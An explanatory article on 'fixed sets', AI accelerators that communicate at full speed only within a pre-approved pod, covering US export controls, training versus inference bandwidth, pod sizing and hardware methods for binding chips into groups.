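# Fixed-set AI chips: accelerators that communicate at high speed only with a pre-approved group

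## What a fixed set is and what it is meant to prevent

A fixed set is a group of AI chips that exchange data at full speed with one another but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The manufacturer chooses the members before the sale, and circuits inside the chips enforce that choice. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs). Engineers call a group of accelerators joined by fast links a pod, so a fixed set is a pod whose members are chosen in advance.

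Fixed sets are a proposal for regulating AI hardware. A buyer could run finished AI models on them and train small ones, but would find it hard to combine many sets into the very big machines that train the largest models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators as an example of what a leading developer uses. A company that only answers customers' questions with a finished model may need just as many, but it can divide them into small groups that never exchange anything, and the proposal depends on that difference.

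The most concrete early version comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Its example is a product with up to 256 accelerators, plus their ordinary processors (CPUs) and network cards, which together cannot communicate with the outside at more than 1 gigabyte per second (the external limit). A developer who wanted to use 100,000 accelerators in one training run would have to join about 390 pods of 256 through connections limited to that rate.

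The bureau's wording requires the limit in only one direction, in or out. That is enough to limit traffic between pods, because any transfer between two pods leaves one and enters the other. If every pod's outgoing traffic is capped, so is what any pod can receive from its neighbors. A pod with slow outgoing and fast incoming traffic could still load a new model quickly from ordinary storage.

A fixed set is meant to limit the size of a single training run. It does not limit how many pods one buyer may own, so someone with a thousand pods can run a thousand copies of a model, or many more if several copies fit in each pod. A country or company worried about mass use of existing models would need another tool.

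### Links inside and between machines

Makers of network equipment quote speeds in gigabits per second (Gb/s), while makers of accelerators quote gigabytes per second (GB/s). A byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gb/s network card moves 50 GB/s. Nvidia adds the two directions together when it advertises its chip-to-chip links, whereas a network card's advertised speed is for each direction. An H100 with "900 GB/s" links can therefore send 450 GB/s while receiving another 450 GB/s.

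Data centers have layers of connections, and the speed drops as the distance grows. Inside a server, eight H100s share a dedicated Nvidia connection called NVLink. In the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia introduced in 2024, NVLink can connect a rack of 72 accelerators. Beyond the rack, data travels over network cards and switches that use the InfiniBand or Ethernet standards. A cluster is a group of racks joined by such a network. The table lists all the speeds in comparable terms.

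| Connection | What it joins | Speed each way |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 generation | 8 accelerators in a server | 450 GB/s per accelerator |
| NVLink, Blackwell generation | 72 accelerators in a rack | 900 GB/s per accelerator |
| PCIe 5.0 | An accelerator and its CPU | About 64 GB/s per accelerator |
| 400 Gb/s network card | Servers and racks in a cluster | 50 GB/s per accelerator |
| External limit in the bureau's example | A whole pod and everything else | 1 GB/s for the pod |

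These speeds keep rising. Network cards that run at 800 Gb/s are already in use, and Nvidia has announced that NVLink will be twice as fast on Rubin as on Blackwell, the generation before it.

Unlike the others, the last row of the table applies to all 256 accelerators at once. With one 400 Gb/s card each, they could ordinarily send 12,800 GB/s out of the pod. The external limit would cut that by a factor of 12,800. The pod would fill 32 eight-accelerator servers or most of four Blackwell racks, so "full speed inside" has to include the ordinary network between those servers or racks as well as NVLink.

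The limit has to cover every route by which data can leave the pod. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a design restricts only the direct links between accelerators, an operator can send data through the PCIe connection to the CPU and from there to other accelerators, with some loss of performance. The bureau's example blocks that route in principle, because it counts the CPUs and network cards as members of the set.

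### Why training needs fast links and inference mostly does not

An AI model is largely a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the accelerators run a batch of training data through the model, measure the errors, and compute the gradient, the set of corrections to the parameters that would reduce those errors. They then apply the corrections. A large training run repeats this many thousands of times.

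Engineers have three standard ways to divide the work when a model or its training data is too large for one accelerator. A toy example shows how much traffic each method creates. Suppose a model has two layers, each a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of parameters, for 2 million parameters in all. Each layer takes in 1,000 numbers per training example and outputs 1,000. Two accelerators must process a batch of 100 examples.

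In data parallelism, each of the two accelerators holds the whole model and processes 50 of the 100 examples. Each then computes a gradient of 2 million numbers from its half of the data. They have to average the two gradients before either can continue, because otherwise their copies of the model would become different. So each accelerator sends 2 million numbers at every step, whatever the size of the batch.

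Pipeline parallelism puts the first layer on one accelerator and the second layer on the other. For each example, the first accelerator sends 1,000 intermediate results to the second, and during training the second sends 1,000 corrections back. With a batch of 100 examples, each accelerator sends 100,000 numbers per step, far fewer than in data parallelism, although the total grows with the batch size.

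Tensor parallelism splits every layer between the two accelerators. Each computes 500 of a layer's 1,000 outputs for every example and needs the other 500 before it can begin the next layer. The volume of data in the toy model is again modest, but both accelerators must stop and wait at each layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and a large model can have about a hundred layers. Engineers therefore normally keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack, where NVLink connects the accelerators, and use data and pipeline parallelism over the slower network between racks.

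The edge of a fixed set therefore falls where builders of large clusters would use data or pipeline parallelism. As a rough example of data parallelism, suppose two pods, each with 256 H100s, jointly train a model with 70 billion parameters, and each pod processes 2 million tokens (word fragments) per step. At two bytes per number, the gradient is 140 gigabytes. Each pod has to send that much to the other at every step, which takes 140 seconds at the external limit of 1 GB/s and about a hundredth of a second over 256 ordinary network cards. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and an H100 in practice performs about 400 trillion operations per second, so the pods would compute for a little over 8 seconds per step and then wait more than two minutes for the gradients to transfer.

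One pod working alone could process all 4 million tokens in about 16 seconds, while the linked pair needs nearly 150 seconds. Connecting the second pod therefore makes the run about nine times slower, which is what a fixed set is supposed to do. This calculation assumes that the pods exchange the full gradient at every step. Low-communication training relaxes that assumption and is the main weakness of the proposal.

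Inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs, has no such exchange. One copy of the model answers each request using its own parameters and leaves them unchanged, so the copies have nothing to average. Only the user's text coming in and the model's text going out cross the edge of the pod. A token fits in four bytes, so a pod that produced a million tokens per second would send about 4 megabytes per second, less than half a percent of a 1 GB/s limit. Loading the 70-billion-parameter model would take a bit over two minutes at 1 GB/s, and an operator does that only when the model changes.

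Inference needs fast links inside the pod because a large model often doesn't fit in the memory of one accelerator. A single copy then runs on several accelerators at once, frequently with tensor parallelism. A fixed set doesn't slow these links, so it avoids the slowdown in inference that a rule slowing every link would cause.

### The 2022 rule and its speed cap on each chip

The United States tried a simpler limit on chip links before anyone proposed fixed sets. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* created two export classifications, 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters needed a license to send either to China, and the bureau reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. The bureau said it imposed the controls because China was using supercomputers and AI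 for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

A chip came under 3A090 only if it met two criteria, one for computing performance and one for communication. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) states the communication criterion: the chip had to have, or be programmable to have, a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more over all its inputs and outputs, counting both directions and excluding connections to volatile memory. Fortune (2023) explained that the government singled out this property because chips with very fast links are uniquely suited to networking together in data centers.

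Nvidia's A100 accelerator had links of exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks the company was selling a Chinese version, the A800, with links of 400 GB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* quotes a company spokesperson to the effect that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", a reply aimed squarely at the word "programmable" in the rule. The H800 followed in 2023 as the Chinese version of the H100. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, Reuters reported that Nvidia had cut the link speed by about half, to around 300 GB/s, while Nvidia itself declined to give the exact differences. (Half of the H100's 900 GB/s would be 450, so the two numbers don't fit together. The figure in general use since then is 400.)

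Both chips were still good for training. The A800 computed as fast as the A100. Nvidia had slowed NVLink, the connection inside the server, but not the network cards between servers, which were separate components already far below 600 GB/s. In a large cluster, data-parallel gradients cross those network cards. The rule therefore restricted the links that matter most for tensor parallelism, which inference also uses, but not the links that connect the servers in a large training cluster. The link-speed test also set no limit on how many A800s or H800s a customer could connect. A separate part of the 2022 rule required a license for certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China, which it defined by the combined computing capacity of the whole machine. However, nothing in the chips enforced that requirement, and a commenter warned, in an objection that the Bureau of Industry and Security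 summarized in 2023, that an operator could quietly enlarge an installation past the threshold later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report.

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it rewrote the tests for 3A090. The new tests use two quantities. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The strictest tier, 3A090.a, covers any data-center chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and also any with at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers somewhat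 weaker chips. The A800, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 4,992, which puts it just inside the strictest tier, and the H800 is far above the threshold.

None of these tests uses link speed. Yet when a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, the bureau replied in the same document that it "retains this parameter". The list of revised criteria does not include it, and anyone classifying a chip has to go by the list.

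The density test serves part of the purpose that link speed had served. Export Compliance Daily quotes an official who said it guards against buyers who "string them together", meaning they combine smaller chips in larger numbers to reach a similar performance. The test restricts the sale of those smaller chips but has no effect on what a customer connects after delivery.

### From a cap on speed to a limit on membership

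A cap on each chip's link speed and a fixed set both restrict communication between chips, but they affect a buyer quite differently. Nothing in the chips prevents a company with 20,000 A800s from joining them all into one cluster. The only technical handicap is that NVLink runs a third slower than on the A100, so the company has a slightly worse supercomputer than it would with A100s. If it instead had 20,000 accelerators in fixed sets of 256, it would have 78 separate machines with full-speed internal links. It would have no supercomputer, but its equipment would be better than the A800s for serving a finished model to customers.

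The bureau raised this alternative in October 2023, in the same document that abandoned the link-speed test. It asked for public comment on "technical solutions" that would stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful general-purpose models, and gave the 256-accelerator set with the 1 GB/s limit as its example. It also sketched how chips might recognize their own group. Each device would give the others a cryptographic signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a particular secret key can produce, and would keep that key in a tamper-proof part of the chip. The bureau asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, estimates of cost and time to market, and evidence that anyone would buy such products.

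The fixed set was originally a way to permit sales that the government would otherwise block under its export rules. As an incentive for chipmakers, a chip with a reliable limit of this kind could be exempted from the 3A090 and 4A090 classifications.

The name "fixed set" comes from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues published in January 2024 at RAND, an American policy research institute. Its subtitle repeats the heading of the bureau's question almost word for word. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, credit the RAND paper with introducing the concept. The paper did introduce the name and the detailed proposal, but the bureau had published the core of the design three months earlier. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also traces the 1 GB/s figure to the bureau.

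The RAND paper also describes a second mechanism, offline licensing. In Ansari's summary, an accelerator would drop to 1 percent of its computing performance when its license ran out, so the owner would have to keep getting new licenses from an authority for as long as the chip was in use. A fixed set needs no renewals because the restriction is in place from the day of sale. An intermediate design, the adjustable cap, lets an authority change the number of connected chips later.

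*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described much the same thing a month after RAND did, under the name "compute caps". Chips would communicate without restriction inside a pre-authorized group, but their communication with anything outside it would be drastically limited. The paper supports the idea mainly by comparing it with outright bans. An export ban keeps accelerators from hospitals and universities as well as weapons laboratories, while a limit on networking targets one use, assembling very large clusters. A limit built into the hardware would also keep working after a chip was smuggled or carelessly resold to a new owner.

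They called this whole family of hardware-enforced rules "highly speculative", with feasibility and robustness unproven, and left the choice of external limit to further research. They also worried about workloads other than AI training that depend on fast networks, and wanted any such limit to leave consumer uses alone. Consumer uses look easy to protect, since a gaming computer gains nothing from thousands of connected GPUs. Scientific computing is harder to protect, because a weather or physics simulation on a large cluster can also depend on fast links between machines.

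Policy writers have since taken up the idea, but as of April 2026 chip makers had not turned it into a product. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets among its enforcement options. Ansari reports that NVLink already provides the fast links within a pod, but that nothing yet enforces the restriction on outside traffic. On a four-point scale of readiness, Ansari gives limits built into the chips the lowest grade, "speculative", which is for concepts without a clear path to implementation. Limits imposed through the data center's infrastructure rate two grades higher, meaning engineers could build them without new research. However, they require the data center's operator to cooperate, which an exporter cannot count on once the chips are abroad. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop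 the largest training runs while still allowing legitimate high-performance computing.

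## Choosing how many chips a pod may contain

The Bureau of Industry and Security put 256 accelerators in its example of a fixed set. Later proposals use 128 or 72. The number matters because a fixed set restricts nothing inside the pod. The pod has to hold the largest model that its owner may serve, and the owner can also use the pod to train any model that fits in its memory and can be trained in a tolerable time. The designer therefore wants the smallest pod that still serves models well.

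### The smallest useful pod

A pod must have at least enough chips to fit the model in memory. Each parameter takes up 1 byte if stored as an 8-bit number and 2 bytes if stored as a 16-bit number. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, needs 810 GB at 16 bits, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this model as its test case and estimates that about ten chips were enough to hold some of the best models of that year.

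Serving a model is expensive on a pod with barely enough memory to hold it. The accelerators must read the parameters from memory to produce another token, and one read can serve many conversations at once. But each conversation also needs its own memory for intermediate results from the text so far, so a pod with little memory to spare can serve only a few at a time.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for creating pods with network equipment in existing data centers, shows how much a pod's output depends on the number of conversations it has room for. Its pod is one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 72 Blackwell accelerators and 13.5 terabytes (TB) of fast memory. The model has 6 trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Fable, and takes up 6 TB at 8 bits per parameter. The rack can run through the model about 90 times a second, generating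 one token per conversation each time. It therefore produces roughly 100,000 tokens per second with a little over 1,000 conversations in progress, but would produce only about 9,000 if it had room for just 100.

Large pods also suit mixture-of-experts models, the design developers now use for their largest models. These models contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and only a few of them process any given token. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that an operator can spread the experts over dozens of chips in a 72-accelerator rack without using the slower network outside it. Nvidia advertises inference 30 times faster on such a rack than on H100s, but the rack also uses a different chip, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the larger pod.

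Scher and Thiergart use 128 H100s as an illustration, and acknowledge that there is little public data on large inference clusters. They took the number from Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, most of which was divided into groups of 128 accelerators that each held one copy of the model. A pod of that size can therefore hold everything needed to train the model, which is much more than is needed to serve it.

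### What fits in memory during training

Training takes more memory per parameter than inference. The conventional method uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for its working value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the value, and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of the next update. Lucid Computing assumes that a developer using 8-bit arithmetic could reduce this to 8 bytes.

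A GB200 rack can hold the training state of a model with about 0.8 trillion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.7 trillion at 8. These are upper limits, because training must also store intermediate results for the examples being processed. The same rack can serve a model of 6 trillion parameters with 7 TB of memory left over.

The rack's CPUs have another 17 TB of slower memory. Lucid Computing treats this memory as usable for training, since the links between CPUs and accelerators are fast. That raises the limit to between 1.9 and 3.8 trillion parameters. Solid-state drives could raise it further, though training would be slower. The company recommends that inspectors count and cap these drives too.

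A pod's limited memory makes it hard to train a model much larger than the ones the pod serves. Lucid Computing gives the example of a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate of Fable's size. The training state would fill the fast memory of 36 to 71 racks, so even a single copy would have to be split across pods and exchange data over the slow links between them.

A fixed set makes it harder to train very large new models, but it does not hinder modifying a model that the pod already serves. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small number of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which avoids most of the 8 to 16 bytes per parameter. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, consists largely of inference, which the pod already performs. Lucid Computing excludes both methods from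 what it claims its design prevents, along with training any new model that fits in one pod.

### A year of training in one pod

A model that fits in memory may still take too long to train. The number of arithmetic operations a pod can perform in a year is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that peak it reaches in practice (the utilization), times the 31.5 million seconds in a year. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. For 128 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

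128 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

A GB200 rack can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations a year at 16 bits and 4.5 × 10²⁴ at 8 bits. Lucid Computing's calculation implies twice the 8-bit figure, around 9 × 10²⁴, because it uses Nvidia's peak specification of 720 quadrillion operations per second. Nvidia notes on its page for the related GB300 that such figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero, which isn't normally the case in training. Without the shortcut, SemiAnalysis lists 5 quadrillion operations per second per chip, or 360 quadrillion for the rack. Even 4.5 × 10²⁴ is probably slightly too high, because Meta reached its 40 percent of peak speed with 16-bit arithmetic, and the faster 8-bit circuits are harder to keep busy.

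The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. One GB200 rack would need a little over two years to reach the European threshold and 22 years to reach the Californian one.

The largest training runs would take the rack even longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That would take the rack 110 years. Lucid Computing's example for the 60-trillion-parameter model is a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take the rack 220 years.

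A single GB200 rack can train models that were impressive until recently. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that training requires 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The training state would occupy 5 to 11 TB, which fits in the rack's memory. The rack would need about nine months to finish at its 8-bit speed, or a year and a half at its 16-bit speed.

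A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, is much harder to train in a single pod. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take a GB200 rack more than eight years even at 8 bits. The shift to mixture-of-experts models has therefore made single-pod training more useful. Further gains in algorithmic efficiency also make a pod of a given size more capable over time. Scher and Thiergart list such gains among the main difficulties for any agreement that limits training.

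### How small is small enough

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip with a second processor that can check and restrict its use. A cluster could run without further checks if its outside connections were slow and it were small enough. It would count as small enough if it could not do anything highly dangerous, or if malicious actors could practically always get a similar amount of unrestricted computing power elsewhere.

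The second test is easier to apply because it doesn't require forecasting what a model will be able to do. If companies can freely rent 72 unrestricted accelerators, for example, restricting what happens inside a 72-accelerator pod achieves little. But that would change under an international agreement covering nearly every AI chip, and the regulator would then have to use the first test and estimate what a year or two of training in one pod could produce.

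An owner with many pods might also train a separate model in each and combine them afterward. One pod could specialize in chemistry and another in programming, with a small program that sends each question to the right model. The pods would exchange almost nothing during training, so a limit on outside traffic would not prevent this. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than one large model, because each part is smaller. They also consider merging the parameters of finished models, and think this is somewhat unlikely to improve performance more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. They propose setting the limits conservatively to allow for these methods. Their estimates are intuitions, not experimental results, but a cautious designer could still choose a pod well below the size that seems dangerous because of them.

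### How fast the racks are growing

The standard commercial rack has kept the same number of accelerators for two generations while becoming much more powerful. Nvidia now sells the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 accelerators like the GB200 version, but 3.5 times its 8-bit speed and about 1.5 times its fast memory. AMD (2026) describes a rival rack, Helios, which also has 72 accelerators and has 50% more memory than Vera Rubin.

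Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, holds 144 accelerators, and The Decoder reports that eight Kyber racks will form a single system of 1,152. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* gives the specifications that Nvidia announced in 2025 for the first Kyber rack. The table compares that rack with the others, and its last column shows the largest model whose training state fits in the accelerators' own memory, at 16 and at 8 bytes per parameter.

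| Pod | Accelerators | Fast memory | 8-bit operations in a year, at 40% utilization | Largest model in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 128 | 10 TB | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.6–1.3 trillion parameters |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 13.4 TB | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8–1.7 trillion |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3–2.6 trillion |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 31 TB | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9–3.9 trillion |
| Kyber with Rubin Ultra (2025 plan) | 144 | 144 TB | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 9–18 trillion |

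A Vera Rubin rack could pass the European threshold in under eight months and repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run in about two and a half months. The planned Kyber rack would pass the European threshold in two months and the Californian one in about 19 months.

Nvidia's Kyber rack may be delayed to 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis, which blames problems with the circuit board in the middle of the rack. Nvidia said nine days later that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that the company did not address the reported delay. Even if Kyber is a year late, Vera Rubin shows that a rack's training capacity can more than triple without adding accelerators.

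If the permitted pod stays at 72 accelerators while developers design models for racks of 144 or more, fixed sets will serve the newest models poorly, and buyers will press for a larger limit. But if the regulator raises the limit to match commercial racks, each new product will increase the amount of training one pod can do.

### Counting chips, performance or memory

A cap on the number of chips is the simplest limit to write and check, but it needs a definition of "chip", and manufacturers' definitions change. A Blackwell accelerator is one package that contains two dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do the computing. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reported in 2025 that Nvidia would start counting dies instead of packages, so its planned Vera Rubin rack became the "NVL144". In 2026 Nvidia went back to counting packages and sold the rack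 as the NVL72.

Nvidia renamed the Kyber rack in the same way. heise online's *Kyber Rack* explains that the rack's original name, NVL576, came from multiplying 144 packages by four dies each. In Nvidia's 2026 naming, the same rack is the NVL144, and "NVL576" refers to a system with four times as many packages. A rule that allowed "576 GPUs" without defining "GPU" could permit either machine.

Chips also differ widely in memory and speed. StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* compares Rubin with the Groq 3, a chip that Nvidia sells for fast inference. A Groq 3 has 500 MB of memory, while a Rubin accelerator has 288 GB, 576 times as much. A full rack of 256 Groq chips, the number in the bureau's example, has less than half the memory of one Rubin accelerator.

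Instead of capping the number of chips in a pod, a regulator could cap the pod's total performance or total memory. To see how much the three caps differ, suppose that in 2023 a regulator had allowed pods of 256 H100s and had defined the limit by chip count, performance or memory. Two chip generations later, a manufacturer wants to build the largest permitted pod from Rubin accelerators.

| Limit, set to match 256 H100s | Rubin accelerators allowed | Fast memory | 8-bit operations in a year |
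|---|---|---|---|
| The original pod | (256 H100s) | 20.5 TB | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 256 chips | 256 | 73.7 TB | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 20.5 TB of fast memory | 71 | 20.4 TB | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| The same 8-bit performance | 28 | 8.1 TB | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |

The training capacity allowed under the chip cap has grown almost ninefold. Another two generations with similar gains would let a 256-chip pod perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations a year, as many as Epoch AI estimates were used for all of Grok 4's training.

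The performance cap holds training capacity steady, but it leaves the pod with only 8.1 TB of memory. A 6-trillion-parameter model would fit at 8 bits, with about 2 TB left for conversations instead of the 7 TB in Lucid Computing's example. The regulator also has to specify the numerical precision at which performance is measured. Rubin gained much more speed at 8 bits than at 16, so a cap on 16-bit performance would allow 63 accelerators instead of 28. The export rules' measure, total processing performance, already adjusts for the length of the numbers and uses the highest result, so it would also allow 28.

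A memory cap tracks the size of the model a pod can serve, so it interferes least with inference. It still lets training capacity grow by a factor of about 2.5 in this example, because Rubin performs more arithmetic per terabyte of memory than the H100 does. The cap also has to cover the memory attached to the CPUs, which can reach 54 TB in a Vera Rubin rack, more than twice the memory of its accelerators.

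Since fixed sets exist to limit training, total performance is the best single unit for the cap. The designer can then recover some of the lost inference capacity by choosing chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. For example, Nvidia's GB300 rack has the same listed 8-bit speed as the GB200 rack but 20 TB of fast memory instead of 13.4 TB. Under a cap equal to the performance of 256 H100s, a pod could contain 101 GB300 accelerators with a total of 28 TB of memory, more than three times as much as the Rubin pod under the same cap.

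## Pairing the chips at manufacture

Once a regulator sets the maximum pod size, the manufacturer has to bind specific chips into a group. Each chip must be able to recognize the other members and prove to an inspector which group it belongs to. Nvidia already builds several of the necessary parts, but uses them to keep a customer's data secret from whoever runs the data center. A fixed set would use similar parts to restrict the chips' owner.

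### An identity for each chip

Suppose a factory is about to turn a rack of 72 accelerators into a pod. To identify the chips reliably, it needs a device key in each one, because anyone can copy a serial number. A device key is a secret number that the chip combines with a message to compute a public-key signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can use it to forge a signature. To test a chip's identity, another device sends it a new random number and checks the signature that comes back. The number changes every time, so an impostor can't reuse a recorded answer.

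The test is worthless if a second copy of the device key exists. O'Gara and colleagues therefore recommend that each chip generate its own keys. The factory then needs to read out only the public key, which it adds to a registry. If factory equipment instead generates the keys and copies them into the chips, security depends on someone deleting the originals. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have a comparable secret key. According to *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia fuses this key into the chip at manufacture and never exposes it to software or the host computer. Nvidia doesn't say there whether the chip generates the key itself.

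A public key doesn't show what kind of device holds it, so the manufacturer signs a certificate, a short statement that links the key to a type of device. Nvidia runs a public web service that supplies such certificates for its hardware. In a fixed set, the certificate would have to distinguish accelerators from CPUs, network cards and switches, because the limit on the pod's size applies to the accelerators.

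A genuine key gives no protection if the chip's owner can change the firmware, the low-level code that uses the key and runs the chip's basic functions. The usual safeguard is a root of trust, a small protected part of the chip on which its other security checks depend. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works in Nvidia's accelerators. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks the fused key and the firmware, and the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.

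In a fixed set, the firmware would probably contain the rule that limits which chips can link at high speed. The owner could not remove this rule, but Nvidia could by signing a version of the firmware without it. The regulator would have to trust whoever signs the firmware for as long as the pod is in use, unless the designers put the rule in circuits that updates cannot change.

### Writing the list of members

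The factory should assemble and test the rack before it makes the pairing permanent, since a faulty chip would otherwise leave the pod one chip short from the start. The tests need the fast links, but if every chip left the production line with those links open, a thief could steal unpaired chips and connect any number of them. A safer design keeps a chip's fast links closed until the chip has a membership list, except when a temporary permission opens them for testing.

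After the tests, the factory reads the public keys of all the devices in the rack and sends them to a signing authority, which could be the manufacturer, a regulator or both jointly. The authority checks that each certificate is genuine, that the pod is within the size limit and that no device is already on another list. Then it signs the list and sends it back.

Each chip verifies the authority's signature and records the list in one-time-programmable memory, which nobody can erase. One type of this memory uses antifuses, which start out disconnected until a high voltage permanently connects them (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). Someone could still connect the remaining antifuses later, so the chip also needs a lock that prevents all further writing.

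The chip needs little of this memory. A list of 72 public keys at 32 bytes each takes up about 2.3 kilobytes, and the certificates would add more. But the chip can instead store a hash of the list, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the list. The list can then stay in ordinary memory, and the chip checks it against the hash every time it starts.

### Starting the pod

When the operator switches on the rack, each chip checks its firmware and its list, then tests the identity of the devices it is connected to. Devices that pass the test agree on session keys, which are temporary secret keys for encrypting the traffic between them. Nvidia's accelerators already agree on such keys with the CPU, using the Diffie–Hellman method. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each side combines its own secret with the value it received, and both arrive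 at the same key. An eavesdropper who sees the two values can't compute the key. The chips in a fixed set would also have to sign these values. Otherwise an intermediary could agree on a separate key with each side and read all the traffic between them.

An identity check at start-up isn't enough, because the owner controls the cables and could connect a chip to a different machine after it passes. Encryption solves this, since an outsider on the line can't read the data or send anything useful. The usual method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message that only a holder of the session key can compute, and the receiving chip rejects any message with the wrong tag. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that both ends keep a running count of messages, so a recorded message fails if someone plays it back.

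O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a high-performance AI chip through its links. Whoever controls the decryption keys can then limit how many chips work together. If future chips lack the circuits for this encryption, they could challenge one another at random moments during operation, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that to be less secure. Data would travel unprotected between challenges.

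Traffic to or from outside the set must take another route, which the hardware keeps within the external limit. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters to monitor this traffic. Today's accelerators already have counters for the data they move, but users can reset them. A secure meter would allow a reset only under conditions the regulator had approved.

An inspector can check the pod remotely through attestation, a signed statement by a device about its own identity and configuration. The inspector sends a random number, and each accelerator returns a signed report containing that number, the accelerator's firmware version and the hash of its membership list. All 72 hashes should match the authority's records. Nvidia's attestation service similarly compares signed reports from the accelerator and the CPU with known-good values, and the customer's software sends secrets to the machine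 only after that check.

It is harder to prove that many separate devices form one machine. In a conference talk on attesting whole Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems" as a remaining challenge. Such binding is meant to prevent relay attacks, in which a device somewhere else responds to the inspector's query, and substitution attacks, in which someone replaces a component with another. A permanent membership list would help against substitution, because a chip that isn't on the list can't join, but it would not show that all 72 chips are in the same room. Location matters less for a fixed set than for data security, because splitting the chips between two buildings doesn't increase their number.

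### Wiring, fuses or a signed list

The cheapest way to fix a pod's membership is through its wiring. The manufacturer connects the 72 accelerators inside the rack and installs no fast port to the outside. This requires no keys, and an inspector can check it by looking. However, the accelerators have the same links as any others, and an owner who opens the rack could add network cards. Wiring also works badly for a pod larger than one rack, because the ports that connect its racks could also connect an extra one. Wiring alone therefore suits mainly small pods that inspectors can visit.

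Permanent fuses put the restriction inside each chip. Once the factory has written the hash of the list of approved chips and locked the memory, no later instruction can add a member. The regulator has to trust the people who program the fuses, but only until they finish, and there is no membership key to steal afterward. However, the pod cannot accept a replacement when a chip fails.

A manufacturer could also store only the authority's public key in permanent memory and let the chip accept any list with a valid signature. The authority could then approve a replacement or operate an adjustable cap. But anyone who stole the authority's secret key could sign a list with 100,000 members, and every pod in use would accept it without any change to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne's design reduces this risk by accepting an update only if enough designated parties have approved it, so a thief would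 need several keys.

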